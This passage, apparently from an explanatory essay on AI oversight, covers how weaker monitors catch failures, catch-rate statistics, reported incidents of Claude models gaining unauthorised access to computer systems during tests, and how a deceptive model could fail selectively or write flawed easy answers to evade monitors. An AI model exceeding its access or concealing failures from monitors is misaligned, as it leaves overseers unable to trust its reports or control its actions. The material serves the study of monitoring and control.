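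Across 16 new models and four subjects, the method's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as capable as the average older one. The method's error didn't grow as the new models moved further ahead of the strongest older one, which is encouraging for a weak overseer. But when the researchers tested each subject separately, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. In coding, the method also beat the simple assumption on all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even with their reasoning hidden.

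Judges from late 2024 badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025. Their estimates were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low for all five models tested, on a scale where the strongest and weakest models of the previous half-year were less than two units apart. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these five models and 0.24 for three others from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges reduced the error by only about half.

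The judge could also recognise the more capable model without noticing mistakes in its work. In one example, it preferred a solution by GLM-5.2 to one by the much weaker gpt-oss-20b because GLM-5.2 gave a full derivation. The judge missed the derivation's mistake about the sum of two squares.

Neither Kaplan's method nor this one needs expert labels on the new model, because both assume that something stays constant from one model to the next. Kaplan's method assumes that the judge's biases stay constant, while this one assumes a constant relation between how a model writes and how capable it is. Dorner and colleagues make no such assumption, which is why their limit is so strict. The reasoning models are an example of what can happen when the assumption fails, and an operator could not have detected the failure from the judges' verdicts at the time.

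### What few flags can prove

The most demanding use of a weaker monitor is to show that a model has not done something seriously harmful. A single confirmed case shows that it has, whatever the monitor's catch rate, but an absence of flags is little evidence that it hasn't unless the catch rate is known.

Suppose a monitor reads all of a model's work for a month and finds no serious failures. If it catches each serious failure with probability C, the chance that it missed all of N failures is (1 − C)^N. With a catch rate of 80%, the clean result rules out two or more failures at 95% confidence. With a catch rate of 17%, it only rules out 17 or more, and with a catch rate of 1%, 299 or more. These figures assume that the monitor catches or misses each failure independently of the others. If the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of failure, a clean record is no evidence of how often that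 kind happened.

Measuring a monitor's catch rate requires a collection of known failures by the model it monitors, and serious failures are rare. A chain of overseers has the same requirement, because each overseer's catch rate has to be measured separately.

A monitor also can't catch problems in transcripts it never reads. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but the search for relevant transcripts had missed a set that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

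This is much better evidence than the first scan, mainly because it covered so much more. Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence about the catch rate. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, the catch rate could plausibly be as low as 47%. They probably weren't a random sample, since people had already found them by similar means.

### Mistakes and concealment

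Most experiments on error prediction concern honest mistakes, which come from gaps in a model's knowledge or reasoning and happen whether or not anyone is checking. A model trying to deceive its overseers could choose when and how to fail. For example, a monitor might catch every failure of nine kinds and none of a tenth. It would catch 90% of honest mistakes if they were spread evenly over the ten kinds, but none of the failures of a model that had learned to fail only in the tenth way.

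Concealment would also undermine assessors and surrogates, because they rely on how difficult a question is. If a capable model deliberately wrote a flawed answer to an easy question, both would rate the answer as safe.

A few experiments did include deception, such as the hidden flaws in Backdoor Code and the "sneaky" prover's wrong solutions. In these experiments, the researchers had instructed or trained the models to deceive in a particular way and knew which answers were deceptive. In Wang's training runs, the weakest judges ended up catching almost no errors even though nobody had told the model to deceive them, which gives some idea of how much worse monitors can do.

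Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions is unlikely, partly because the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and partly because monitoring and other safeguards would be likely to prevent much of the harm. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and to alignment training. They found that the evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

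The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it isn't an independent measurement of how well the monitoring works. Its reasoning is still relevant to weaker monitors, which only have to catch crude attempts as long as the monitored model can't hide a serious failure well. That argument weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic acknowledges in the report that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. After such a change, the assurance would have to come more from monitoring, and the catch rates measured on earlier models might no longer apply.
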